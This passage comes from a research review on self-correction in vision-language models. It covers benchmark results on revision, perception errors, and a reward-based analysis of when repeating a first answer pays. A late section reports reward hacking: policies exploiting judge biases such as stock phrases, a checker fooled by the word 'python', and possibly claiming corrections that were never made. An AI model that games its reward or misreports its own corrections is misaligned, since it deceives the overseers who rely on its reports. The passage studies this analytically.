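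A third method, choosing among several answers with a separate judging model, did about as well as refinement for the commercial models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 67.6% on MMMU with both methods. It did better with refinement on MathVista, while Claude 3 Haiku did slightly better with the judge.

Judging from the percentages, each benchmark had only about 210 questions, so each commercial model's gain is 10 to 15 questions. All four comparisons show an improvement, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gains, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

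Ahmadpour and colleagues suggest that stronger base models are better at criticising their own work, but their accuracy figures don't fit this well. Before refining their answers, Claude 3 Haiku scored lower on MMMU than all three open-weight models, and GPT-4o mini scored lower on MathVista than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The commercial models may have had some other advantage, such as better training in following requests for criticism.

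The option to stop refining may also matter. Refinement lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MathVista score by about 2 points here, compared with 8 in Wang and colleagues' test, where a prompt asked the model to revise every answer and hinted at an error. The two tests used different samples and procedures, so comparing them can't isolate the cause, but a model that can leave its answer alone has fewer chances to make a correct answer wrong.

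The gains may not extend to simpler questions about what an image shows. Ahmadpour and colleagues write that refinement helped slightly with reading text and judging image quality on MMBench, but their MMBench results include no refinement scores. GPT-4V's large losses in the region-naming test show that a commercial model can also do badly when reviewing a visual judgement.

### The results together

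The table gives accuracy or average benchmark scores before and after revision. Liao and colleagues' rows show one round of revision on ADE20k, and Ding and Zhang's show three rounds. He and colleagues' rows give averages over six benchmarks for the prompt about missed details. For Ahmadpour and colleagues, the "before" score is for a step-by-step answer. Rates marked ≈ are estimates from published verdict scores, and those marked ≥ are the lowest values consistent with the accuracies.

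| Model | Test | Before | After | Net gain | R and H (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Region naming | 35.9 | 30.9 | −4.9 | R ≈ 5, H ≈ 23 | Liao and colleagues |
| ViP-LLaVA 13B | Region naming | 35.9 | 27.7 | −8.1 | R ≈ 5, H ≈ 31 | Liao and colleagues |
| CogVLM | Region naming | 16.0 | 8.3 | −7.7 | R ≈ 3, H ≈ 65 | Liao and colleagues |
| GPT-4V | Region naming | 40.4 | 22.3 | −18.0 | H ≥ 44 | Liao and colleagues |
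| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 8B | Six benchmarks | 63.7 | 57.7 | −6.1 | H ≥ 9 | He and colleagues |
| InternLM-XComposer-2 7B | Six benchmarks | 63.4 | 56.9 | −6.5 | H ≥ 10 | He and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Six benchmarks | 53.1 | 42.1 | −11.0 | H ≥ 20 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Eight benchmarks | 55.4 | 50.2 | −5.2 | H ≥ 9 | Wang and colleagues |
| LLaVA-CoT 11B | Eight benchmarks | 63.2 | 63.0 | −0.2 | – | Ding and Zhang |
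| Mulberry 11B | Eight benchmarks | 63.9 | 63.8 | −0.1 | – | Ding and Zhang |
| LlamaV-o1 11B | Eight benchmarks | 63.4 | 48.2 | −15.2 | – | Ding and Zhang |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MathVista, MMMU | 53.9 | 52.7 | −1.2 | H ≥ 2 | Ahmadpour and colleagues |
| Mulberry 8B | MathVista, MMMU | 50.5 | 48.0 | −2.6 | H ≥ 5 | Ahmadpour and colleagues |
| InternVL2.5 8B | MathVista, MMMU | 54.1 | 50.1 | −4.0 | H ≥ 7 | Ahmadpour and colleagues |
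| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MathVista, MMMU | 73.1 | 78.6 | +5.5 | R ≥ 20 | Ahmadpour and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini | MathVista | 65.9 | 73.0 | +7.1 | R ≥ 20 | Ahmadpour and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Haiku | MMMU | 36.7 | 42.9 | +6.2 | R ≥ 9 | Ahmadpour and colleagues |

Most of the open-weight models in the table have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2023 to early 2025. Wang and colleagues write that revision also lowered accuracy for the other models they compared, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, but they publish only first-answer scores for those models. One of them is Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy rose in Ahmadpour and colleagues' tests, so the claim does not hold for every way of asking a model to reconsider.

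The closest evidence on more recent models comes from *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of interactive visual grounding, in which models link language to what is in an image. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changed their own selections 17 times, GPT-5.4 six times and GPT-5.4 Mini once. About half of GPT-5.5's changes introduced an error or replaced one wrong choice with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more successful at correcting wrong selections.

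Those counts suggest that unprompted correction was still uncommon in these models, though some of the changes may have followed new information in the conversation. They don't show whether asking a model to reconsider a finished answer would raise accuracy.

VLMs that haven't been trained to revise their answers usually don't improve when asked to reconsider. Small open-weight models are more likely to lose accuracy than gain it, and majority voting is a better use of extra computation on the reasoning tasks tested. Some commercial models can improve on such tasks when they criticise their answers and can choose to stop. It is not yet known whether the strongest VLMs of late 2026 do so reliably.

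## Why are visual mistakes hard for a model to find in its own answer?

When a VLM reviews its answer, the text already contains its reading of the image. If that reading is wrong, the rest of the answer can still be consistent with it, so checking the text alone won't reveal the mistake.

### Reasoning slips and misread images

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 48 in 2023 and 60 in 2024, and the question asks for the percentage increase, which is 25%. A model might read both bars correctly but divide the difference of 12 by 60 instead of 48 and answer 20%. It can find this mistake by rereading its text, because the text contains the right numbers and a division that doesn't fit the question.

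Suppose the model misreads the first bar in the chart as 40. It writes that sales rose by 20 from 40, an increase of 50%. The arithmetic is correct, so redoing it gives 50% again. The only evidence of the mistake is in the chart, so the model has to read the bar again to find it.

Even that second reading has limits. A typical VLM converts the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, called image tokens, before it writes anything, and it uses the same tokens whenever it returns to the image. It may pick up something it missed the first time, but it can't recover detail that the tokens don't contain. It also rereads the bar with "40" already in its answer, which may influence what it reads.

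*See, Think, Use* (2026) separates errors in reading the image from errors in reasoning by replacing the image with a correct written description. If the model answers correctly from the description after getting it wrong with the image, it probably misread the image. A variant uses the model's own description instead, to test how well it reasons from what it perceived.

### Choosing among its own answers

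Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, tested whether VLMs trained by reinforcement learning can recognise their own correct answers. They had each model answer every question four or eight times, then compared majority voting with showing the model all its answers and having it pick the best. Voting works if the model is right often enough, but picking also requires the model to tell a good answer from a bad one.

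The tests used 754 geometry problems from a collection called GeoQA and 1,000 questions from MathVista. These are the accuracies, in percent, with eight candidates:

| Model | GeoQA: vote | GeoQA: pick with image | GeoQA: pick without image | MathVista: vote | MathVista: pick with image | MathVista: pick without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL 2B | 35.1 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 56.4 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
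| R1-VL 7B | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 66.0 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker 3B | 48.3 | 23.5 | 28.0 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 45.1 |
| VLAA-Thinker 7B | 57.7 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 66.2 |
| VL-Rethinker 7B | 62.1 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 75.6 | 73.9 | 71.4 |

Including the four-candidate tests, voting beat picking with the image in 19 of 20 comparisons and lost the other by 0.3 points. Picking could even be worse than answering once. With four candidates on GeoQA, VLAA-Thinker 3B scored 27.5% by picking and 44.2% with a single answer. Wu, Li and colleagues attribute this to the model solving the problem again instead of comparing the candidates, so its picking score doesn't measure judgement alone.

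The columns without the image come from a test of whether the models used it when judging. Hiding the image lowered accuracy in nine of the 20 comparisons, raised it in ten and made no difference in one. The average change was about a tenth of a point. This suggests that most of these models got little out of the image when checking their answers, though VLAA-Thinker 7B lost 4 to 7 points on MathVista without it. Wu, Li and colleagues write in their introduction that the models judge better without the image, but these numbers don't support that as a general claim.

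The paper's title refers to "aha moments", passages in which a model stops to check its work or changes course. Another language model searched the answers for them. Selected answers that contained one were right 28% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. This is within 6 points of each model's accuracy on GeoQA when voting among four answers. Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that aha moments bring no measurable gain. That may be true, but they don't report the accuracy of answers without such passages, and a model may well backtrack more often on harder questions.

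### What a good critique changes

An older benchmark, *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of what goes wrong during a review. Trained annotators marked each reasoning step in 1,645 answers from seven VLMs as right or wrong and explained every error. Wu, Ding and colleagues then had 24 VLMs critique the answers, and tested how well most of these models could correct the answers using either their own critiques or the annotators'.

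Their main measure, "correction gain", is the recovery rate minus the harm rate, R − H. Unlike net gain, it ignores first-answer accuracy.

| Model | R − H with human critique | R − H with own critique | R − H with own critique after looking back |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 52.7 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| InternVL2 26B | 59.3 | 6.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 | 34.9 |

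About 69% of the answers in the test set were already right, so GPT-4o's score of 28.8, the difference in points between R and H, corresponds to an accuracy gain of at most 9 points. If H were above about 23%, accuracy would fall. Several smaller models had negative scores with their own critiques, including DeepSeek-VL 7B at −17.9.

Models correct answers much better with human critiques than with their own, partly because a human critique reveals whether the answer is right. An annotator explaining a misread number may well also state the correct one. This also isn't quite self-correction, because the answer under review often came from a different model.

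Wu, Ding and colleagues scored each critic on how well it identified wrong answers and wrong steps and explained what was wrong. GPT-4o scored lower on perception tasks than on reasoning tasks (46.8 against 55.7), while human experts scored higher on perception (88.5 against 84.6). The researchers also examined 100 faulty critiques by hand. Among those on reasoning tasks, perception errors were the sole cause of 38% and part of the cause of another 22%. In one example, the critic accepted values that the answer had misread.

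All of the critics also marked fewer answers or steps wrong than the annotators did. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models revise too readily. The tests of plain correction prompts showed that a prompt hinting at a mistake can make a VLM change many right answers, but a VLM asked to judge each step tends to approve it. The request seems to affect the response at least as much as the evidence does.

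In LOOKBACK, shown in the last column of the table, the model turns each claim in the answer into a short question, such as "What is the value of the 2023 bar?", answers it from the image, and writes its critique from the results. On average, this raised critique scores by 13.4 points on perception tasks and 7.1 on reasoning tasks. As with Liao and colleagues' narrower checks, the same model, given the same image, could find errors that it had missed in an open-ended review.

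### Attention to the image in long answers

One possible reason a model misses such errors is that it relies less on the image as its answer grows. In *Reflect to Inform*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this through attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In the VLM they examined, the weight on the image tokens fell as the answer got longer. They call this "visual drift" and argue that the model relies instead on what its own text makes likely.

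The fading attention to the image is weaker evidence than it seems, because attention weights add up to a fixed total. Each new word of text can take some of the image's share, even if the model is still using the image well. High attention also doesn't prove that the model read the right detail.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a marked "reflection" passage in which it re-examines the image, using examples built from the model's own reasoning. They call the method Visual Re-Examination, or Visual Reflection Enhancement. The trained model gets no crop or second image, yet its attention to the original image rose sharply inside the reflection passage, well past the point where the untrained model's attention had faded. In one case, its attention was scattered over the background at first and then settled on a dustpan whose colour the model had got wrong.

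Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 83.8% on V\*-Bench, which asks about small details in high-resolution images, and from 68.2% to 71.2% on MathVista. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, average accuracy rose from 83.7% to 88.8%, but it rose 14.8 points on questions written by people and fell 4.5 points on the rest.

These gains are measured against the untrained model, so they don't show how often reflection fixed an answer. Training may also have improved the first reading. The worked examples contain both real and doubtful corrections. In one, the model counts a single person in a small oil painting, then looks again and finds an adult holding a child. In another, from partway through training, it calculates that a circle's diameter is 10, then states without justification that "the actual length" is 10√2, which happens to be the right option.

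The model that scored reflections for the reward could not see the image, so it could only judge whether the text read like a second look at the image.

### More reasoning about the same image

Current models still make visual mistakes that surprise people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more computation to reason before answering helped far less with these questions than with text and symbolic ones. The researchers chose questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong, so the 73% may not hold for ordinary use. Still, we would expect extra reasoning to have a weak effect if the missing information is in the image.

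*You Only Think Once* (2026) describes how a small model that is unsure what it saw can keep correcting itself until it runs out of tokens. On competition maths problems with diagrams, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 used up its 32,000-token limit this way in 31.8% of attempts. In those attempts, it kept returning to unclear details, such as crowded labels or a tiny right-angle marker, without seeing them more clearly. When it finished, it was right 62.2% of the time. The 4-billion-parameter version usually finished, so this is partly a problem of small models.

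Other perceptual errors are less persistent. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. A model that misreads an image once may therefore read it correctly on a fresh attempt. This could help explain why voting did so well in the tests by Wu, Li and colleagues, because each vote includes a new reading of the image, whereas a review starts from the old one.

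Fresh attempts don't fix every visual mistake. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual perception, gave eight models three tries at each of its 2,876 items. For 16% of all items, and 61.8% of the counting items, no model answered correctly on any try. (GPT-6 Astra was tested later and is not one of the eight.) If every model misreads an item on every try, neither voting nor asking again is likely to help.

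### Giving the model something new to look at

Another approach is to show the model new images in addition to the original. This only helps if the model reads them correctly, and even the strongest models often don't. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on interactive visual puzzles. In the tasks where the models manipulated objects and could see the results, misperception still caused 48 of their 63 failures.

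Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, gave models a picture of their own guess. In one task, the model must give the coordinates of an item in a table or chart. Software then marks that spot with a red dot and returns a small crop centred on it. The model can move the dot or accept the answer, but it gets no feedback on whether the dot is in the right place.

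Untrained models gained little from the crops. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 5.3% with one guess and 5.6% with the crops, and it repeated its earlier guess in 77.3% of cases. Repetition wasn't the only problem, since on bar charts the model repeated itself in just 14.7% of cases and its accuracy still fell from 13.1% to 12.0%. The untrained Qwen3-VL-4B improved more in a second task, where software draws the model's proposed path on a picture of a maze. Its accuracy on small mazes rose from 8.4% to 34.0%, perhaps because a line through an obstacle is easier to notice than a misplaced dot.

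Tang and colleagues then trained models to use the feedback, with a method they call VRRL. The method fine-tunes a model on examples of successful corrections, then applies reinforcement learning with two changes meant to help the model recover from mistakes. The first is to update the model only on a randomly chosen later part of each attempt, so that it practises continuing from a bad guess without also learning to make that guess. The second is to store failed attempts and have the model resume from them. VRRL also rewards improvement between guesses.

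They trained on small tables and tested on larger tables, different queries and two kinds of chart. These are the average accuracies on the unfamiliar tests, in percent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, one guess | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| None, with crops | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, one guess | 30.1 | 70.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with crops | 40.0 | 73.2 |
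| VRRL, with crops | 45.7 | 78.4 |

The benefit of VRRL was uneven. On larger tables, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% with both VRRL and one-guess training. Some of the benefit also came from better first guesses rather than correction. When Tang and colleagues used only the store of failed attempts, the 3-billion-parameter model stopped revising altogether, yet its average still rose to 42.6%.

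The maze results isolate the effect of revision better. On mazes larger than those used in training, revising raised the accuracy of the VRRL-trained Qwen3-VL-4B by 23.0 points, to 52.2%. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model instead learned to propose one path and stop, even though fine-tuning had already taught it to revise.

*Think, Look, and Revise* (Cheng, Goel and Bilen, 2026) addresses a different source of error, the tools a model uses to examine an image. Its models can call an object detector, a zoom function, an edge detector and a depth estimator, any of which can return a misleading result. If the question is about a "dark cave wall decor photo" and the detector marks some other photo, a model that relies on that result will answer about the wrong object. The paper's method, ReVISE, trains the model to compare each result with the image and the question and, if the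 result seems wrong, to retry with a better request or fall back on its own reading of the image.

With ReVISE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 76.5% to 92.9% on CountBench, a counting test, and from 74.4% to 86.2% on CVBench, which covers counting and spatial relations. Much of this gain came from training alone, since the same model reached 86.9% and 83.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without the tools. ReVISE scored 6 and about 3 points higher than that, and 1.3 points higher on average across all nine benchmarks.

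ReVISE also lowered the original model's accuracy from 68.1% to 65.2% on MathVista and from 52.0% to 50.8% on MMMU. Cheng and colleagues explain that these benchmarks depend more on knowledge and abstract problem-solving than on locating objects. That is plausible, but ordinary training without the tools lowered accuracy on MathVista even more, so checking tool results probably didn't cause the drop.

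### Does a new crop count as external feedback?

Huang and colleagues define intrinsic self-correction as working without external tools, so on a strict reading neither VRRL nor ReVISE qualifies. The object detector is the clearest example of an external tool, because it is a separately trained model and may recognise things that the VLM does not.

It is harder to say whether the red dot counts as external feedback. Software draws it using only the image and the model's guess, without using the correct answer. But an interpreter's error message also depends only on the program and fixed rules, and it clearly counts as external feedback. Software runs the code in one case and finds a pair of coordinates on a page in the other, and the model can't do either reliably.

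An error message and a misplaced crop differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement. An error message states that something failed. A crop centred on the wrong cell reveals a failure only if the model compares it with the question, which the untrained models mostly did not do. A path drawn through a wall falls between these cases, because recognising the mistake takes little judgement.

Whether the crop counts therefore depends on what an experiment is meant to test. It allows a fair test of whether a model can judge its own answer, because the model still makes the judgment. But it can't show whether the model would improve from the original input alone, so recovery and harm rates measured this way shouldn't be averaged with those from a plain request to reconsider. LOOKBACK and Visual Re-Examination meet the stricter standard at test time, because the model works only from the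 original image and its own text. They are also easier to apply widely, since Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their own kind of visual feedback isn't readily available for tasks such as open-ended questions about photographs, where an answer may have no location or path to draw.

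## Why can repeating the first answer earn the most reward?

In most of the tests so far, asking a model to reconsider its answer improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it. Reinforcement learning can then teach the model to repeat its first answer. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, and revising lowers accuracy on average, then rollouts that repeat the first answer earn more reward than rollouts that change it, and training makes repetition more likely.

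Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *MM-ReCoder* for a VLM they trained to write code that reproduces a chart. When the model's first program already ran, a different program would earn less reward on average, which "encourages the model to repeat its solution". This was not intrinsic self-correction, because the model could see the chart its code had drawn, but the explanation applies whenever revising lowers the average reward.

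### Revising everything or nothing

Suppose a model answers a question twice and gets a reward of 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected reward is the accuracy of its second answers. If the model revises every answer, its accuracy changes from p, the first-answer accuracy, by a net gain of (1 − p)R − pH, where R is the recovery rate and H is the harm rate. If it repeats every first answer, its accuracy stays at p, so repeating earns more than revising whenever the net gain from revising is negative.

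Revising everything therefore pays when (1 − p)R > pH. Adding pR to both sides gives R > p(R + H), or

p < R/(R + H).

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. It depends only on the ratio of R to H, so doubling both rates would double the gain or loss without changing the break-even accuracy.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same condition as R > H × p/(1 − p). The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 when p is 75% and 19 when p is 95%. A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than 1 in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

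Two of the models that Zhang tested on BoolQ, the yes/no reading test, fall on opposite sides of the line:

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 2,762 | 2,767 |
| Right to wrong | 159 | 40 |
| Wrong to right | 122 | 96 |
| Wrong to wrong | 227 | 367 |
| First-answer accuracy, p | 89.3% | 85.8% |
| Recovery rate, R | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Harm rate, H | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Break-even accuracy | 86.5% | 93.6% |
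| Net gain | −1.1 points | +1.7 points |

Llama was better than Olmo at correcting wrong answers, but it started above its break-even accuracy, so revision lowered its score. Olmo so rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one that revision could raise its accuracy. If Llama had started at Olmo's 85.8% and corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates as before, revision would have raised its accuracy by about 0.3 points.

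Because BoolQ has only two possible answers, there is a simpler way to see the result. Llama's revisions changed 281 answers between right and wrong, and only 43% of those ended up right. For Olmo the figure was 71% of 136. On a yes/no test, switching pays only if more than half of the switches are correct. (If both kinds of change were equally likely, a gap as large as Llama's would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so its loss is probably real, but it is small.)

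### Revising only the doubtful answers

A model could revise only the answers that look doubtful and repeat the rest, which makes it harder to prove that always repeating the first answer earns the most reward.

Take a group of first answers that look alike to the model, for instance because it gave each of them a similar probability. Let b be the share of them that are right. We can call b the model's belief that such an answer is right, provided its confidence is accurate. Revising the group pays when

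b < R/(R + H),

where R and H are now the rates within that group. The best policy revises every group below its threshold and repeats every group above it. Always repeating is the best policy only if the model can't recognise any group that falls below the threshold.

Suppose, in an invented example using Llama's BoolQ rates, that a model gives 1,000 answers. It is confident about 800, of which 95% are right, and unsure about 200, of which 66.5% are right. Overall accuracy is 89.3%, as before. Revising the confident answers corrects 14 wrong ones and spoils about 41 right ones. Revising the unsure answers corrects about 23 and spoils 7. Revising everything therefore leaves 11 fewer right answers, while revising only the unsure ones adds 16. A model that could sort its answers this well would earn less reward if it always repeated its first answer.

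The example assumes that R and H are the same in both groups, but when a model is unsure, its wrong answers are probably harder to repair and its right answers easier to spoil. If R fell to 20% and H rose to 15% among the unsure answers, their threshold would drop to 57%. Their accuracy of 66.5% would then be above the threshold, and repeating every answer would again be best.

A model can even do best by repeating an answer that is probably wrong. Suppose it gives its first answer to a four-choice question a 40% chance of being right and each of the others 20%. Switching to any other answer would halve its chance of success. In the formula, a switch has H = 100% and R = 33%, so the threshold is 25%, which is below the first answer's 40%.

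Reitich reports one experiment in which it was best to keep the first answer at every level of problem complexity. Llama 3.2 solved arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading another model's worked solution. Rates estimated from two batches of problems predicted that using the second answer would lower accuracy on the third batch at all five levels. Always using the second answer gave 64.9% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the first answers. This was not intrinsic self-correction, because the extra text came from a different model, but the same calculation applies.

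In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each GSM8K maths problem and a second model chose between them. For problems of up to three sentences, the choice repaired about 14% of wrong first answers and spoiled under 1% of right ones. For problems of six sentences or more, it repaired 4% and spoiled 7.5%. These long problems had the lowest starting accuracy, 53.7%, but keeping the first answer was still better, because choosing would have helped only below the break-even accuracy of about 35%. Reitich picked sentence count after comparing six features, and there were only 134 long problems, so the exact rates may not replicate. The example still shows why low confidence alone is a poor reason to revise.

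Zhang's gate, a separate classifier, made revision worthwhile for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, which suggests that some models have recognisable groups below the threshold. Reinforcement learning would have to teach the model to make the same distinction itself.

### Adding a cost

Revising may also lower the reward. A second full solution is longer than a copied answer, and some training setups penalise long outputs or give no reward to an output that runs out of tokens. A penalty for drifting from the reference model can also discourage revising if the reference usually repeats its answer, though it discourages repeating if the reference usually revises.

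Let c be the extra cost of revising, measured in the same units as the reward. Revising now pays only when (1 − b)R − bH > c, which lowers the threshold to

b < (R − c)/(R + H).

For Olmo, a penalty of 0.02 per revision, equivalent to two points of accuracy, lowers the threshold from 93.6% to 84.5%. Its first answers were 85.8% right, so revising all of them would now earn less reward than repeating them, because revision raised accuracy by only 1.7 points.

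A heavier penalty for spoiling a right answer can have the same effect. Zhang gives a formula in which spoiling a right answer counts λ times as much as repairing a wrong one, although the experiments all use λ = 1. Without other penalties, the threshold is R/(R + λH). With λ = 3, Olmo's threshold falls to 82.9%, and repeating the first answer again earns the most reward.

In *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, Liang and Kawaguchi (2026) built a small controller around this kind of comparison. At each step, it estimates how likely each option is to lead to a right answer, subtracts a penalty for computing time and picks the option with the highest score. In one test, a judge's feedback guided up to four rounds of revision on reasoning problems. First drafts were right 60.3% of the time, and always running every round raised this to 68.8%.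 The controller reached 68.4% with about half the computation. Revision clearly helped in that setting, so the controller's main contribution was to skip rounds with too little expected benefit to justify the computation.

### Many rounds of revision

More rounds don't rescue a revision procedure that starts above its break-even accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show why. If R and H stay the same in every round, the accuracy after round t is

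pₜ = (1 − H)pₜ₋₁ + R(1 − pₜ₋₁).

The first term counts right answers that survive the round, and the second counts wrong answers that it repairs. To find where this leads, set pₜ equal to pₜ₋₁. The repairs must then balance the losses, which happens at p* = R/(R + H). The accuracy that many rounds approach is therefore the same as the break-even accuracy for one round. Subtracting p* from both sides of the recursion gives

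pₜ − p* = (1 − R − H)ᵗ × (p₀ − p*).

As long as R + H is between 0 and 1, each round closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to p*. A model that starts below p* climbs towards it, and one that starts above sinks towards it. Applied to Zhang's two models, the formula predicts these accuracies, in percent:

| | First answer | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
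| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.3 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 86.7 | 86.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 85.8 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 91.4 | 93.6 |

Only the first two columns are measurements. The rest assume constant rates.

Yang and colleagues compared such predictions with five real rounds of revision, using eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. The predicted curves fitted well, and for Llama 3 8B the two rates stayed nearly constant. When the researchers artificially set this model's starting accuracy to different values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged on the same final value. With the prompt "Are you sure?", the limit on GSM8K was below the starting accuracy, and accuracy fell with each round.

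They overstate their theory when they say it "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" because accuracy can't rise past the limit. The limit applies to a model that revises every answer with fixed rates. A model that chooses which answers to revise can exceed it, and training can move the limit by changing the rates.

The rates may also change over many rounds. Early rounds will tend to fix the wrong answers that are easiest to repair and leave the harder ones, so R should fall. Olmo's predicted climb to 93.6% is therefore probably too optimistic. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) derives the same condition for teams of AI agents that revise their answers, and it also calls the long-run limit an extrapolation that depends on unchanging rates.

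If each round of revision carries a penalty, even a helpful procedure should eventually stop. At Olmo's rates, successive rounds would add 1.7, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points. With a penalty of one point per round, stopping after the third would earn more than continuing. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) analyses this decision for models that improve their code using test results as feedback. The procedure always keeps the best program so far, so the harm rate is effectively zero. Most of the improvement still came in the first three or four of ten rounds, and the best policy was to stop once the program's score passed a threshold. Repeating an answer can therefore earn more than revising it, even when revision never does damage, if the likely gain is smaller than the penalty.

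### When another model gives the reward

The argument so far assumes a checker that is always right. The judge behind a learned reward sometimes makes mistakes.

Say the judge accepts a right answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability f, in both turns. If a share a of the answers are right, the expected reward is sa + f(1 − a), which equals f + (s − f)a. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, give this relation for a single answer. The comparison between two answers follows by elementary subtraction. The f cancels, leaving

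expected reward gain from revising = (s − f) × net gain.

As long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones (s > f), its errors shrink the change in reward from revising without changing its sign. If revision lowers accuracy, the policy therefore still earns more by repeating its first answer. If s were less than f, the sign would flip, and the policy would earn more by revising exactly when revision lowered accuracy.

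One model judge in the survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so s − f was about 0.50. If those rates applied to BoolQ, Olmo's gain of 1.7 points would add only 0.9 points of reward, and Llama's loss of 1.1 points would subtract only 0.6. With a penalty of one point per revision, Olmo would then earn more by repeating its answer, whereas with a perfect checker and the same penalty it would earn more by revising. In general, a penalty of c with an imperfect judge has the same effect as a penalty of c/(s − f) with a perfect one.

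*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how such errors affect training with GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, but this doesn't fully undo the shrinking, because the judge's random errors add variation of their own. In the paper's theory, the gap in advantage between right and wrong outputs is (s − f) divided by that standard deviation. For a model that is right 89.3% of the time, the judge above would cut the gap from 3.2 to 1.2.

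Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that accuracy rises when s − f is positive, drifts when it is zero and falls when it is negative. Experiments with a small model learning to write Python showed the same switch from rising to falling accuracy. They conclude that noise mostly changes how fast a model learns rather than its final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi add that training has a limited budget in practice, so slower learning often means lower final accuracy. In one set of results they report, with s − f at 0.3, the trained model scored about 15 or 16 instead of 20.8. In another study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

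All of this assumes that the judge treats both turns alike. If it is more lenient towards revised answers and accepts them with an extra probability d, whether right or wrong, the expected gain becomes

(s − f) × net gain + d.

With the same judge, a bias of just 0.6 percentage points in favour of revised text would make revising earn Llama more reward than repeating, even though revising lowers its accuracy. A bias of 0.9 points against revised text would make repeating earn Olmo more reward, even though revising raises its accuracy. When the true gain from revising is this small, the judge's bias can easily affect the reward more than the correctness of the answers does.

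Known biases are much larger than a percentage point. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought process:" led one 70-billion-parameter judge to accept 80.6% of wrong responses on average. Policies also learn to exploit such weaknesses. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, training with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. If a judge gives higher scores to responses with phrases such as "on checking again, I found an error", a policy may learn to claim corrections without making them. We therefore can't predict whether a learned reward will lead to repetition without knowing how the judge scores revised text.

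The acceptance rates can also shift as the policy changes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a Gemma 3 model on maths problems, using the model's own judgements as the reward. In three of five runs, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy changed by at most about one point. In two of those runs, the researchers also consulted a different judge, and its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 34.5% to over 60%. A calculation based on the judge's pre-training error rates would have been out of date by the end of the run.

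### Why training might stop at repetition

The calculation compares repetition with the revisions a model can make now. Training changes p, R and H, so repetition may not be the best policy the model could learn.

First-answer accuracy usually rises during training, and this alone favours repetition. A model with Olmo's rates gains from revising when its first-answer accuracy is 85.8%, but would lose once that accuracy passed 93.6%. The ratio of R to H has to grow with p for revision to remain worthwhile.

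It may do so. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked how often a text model wrote "Wait" after a reasoning step during reinforcement learning. The rate rose from 47.1% to 73.7% after steps with an inserted error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% after error-free steps. "Wait" therefore became a somewhat better sign of an error, though false alarms also became more common. These rates measure how often the model wrote a word, not how often it changed an answer. We can't work out from them how R and H changed, but they make it unlikely that both stayed fixed.

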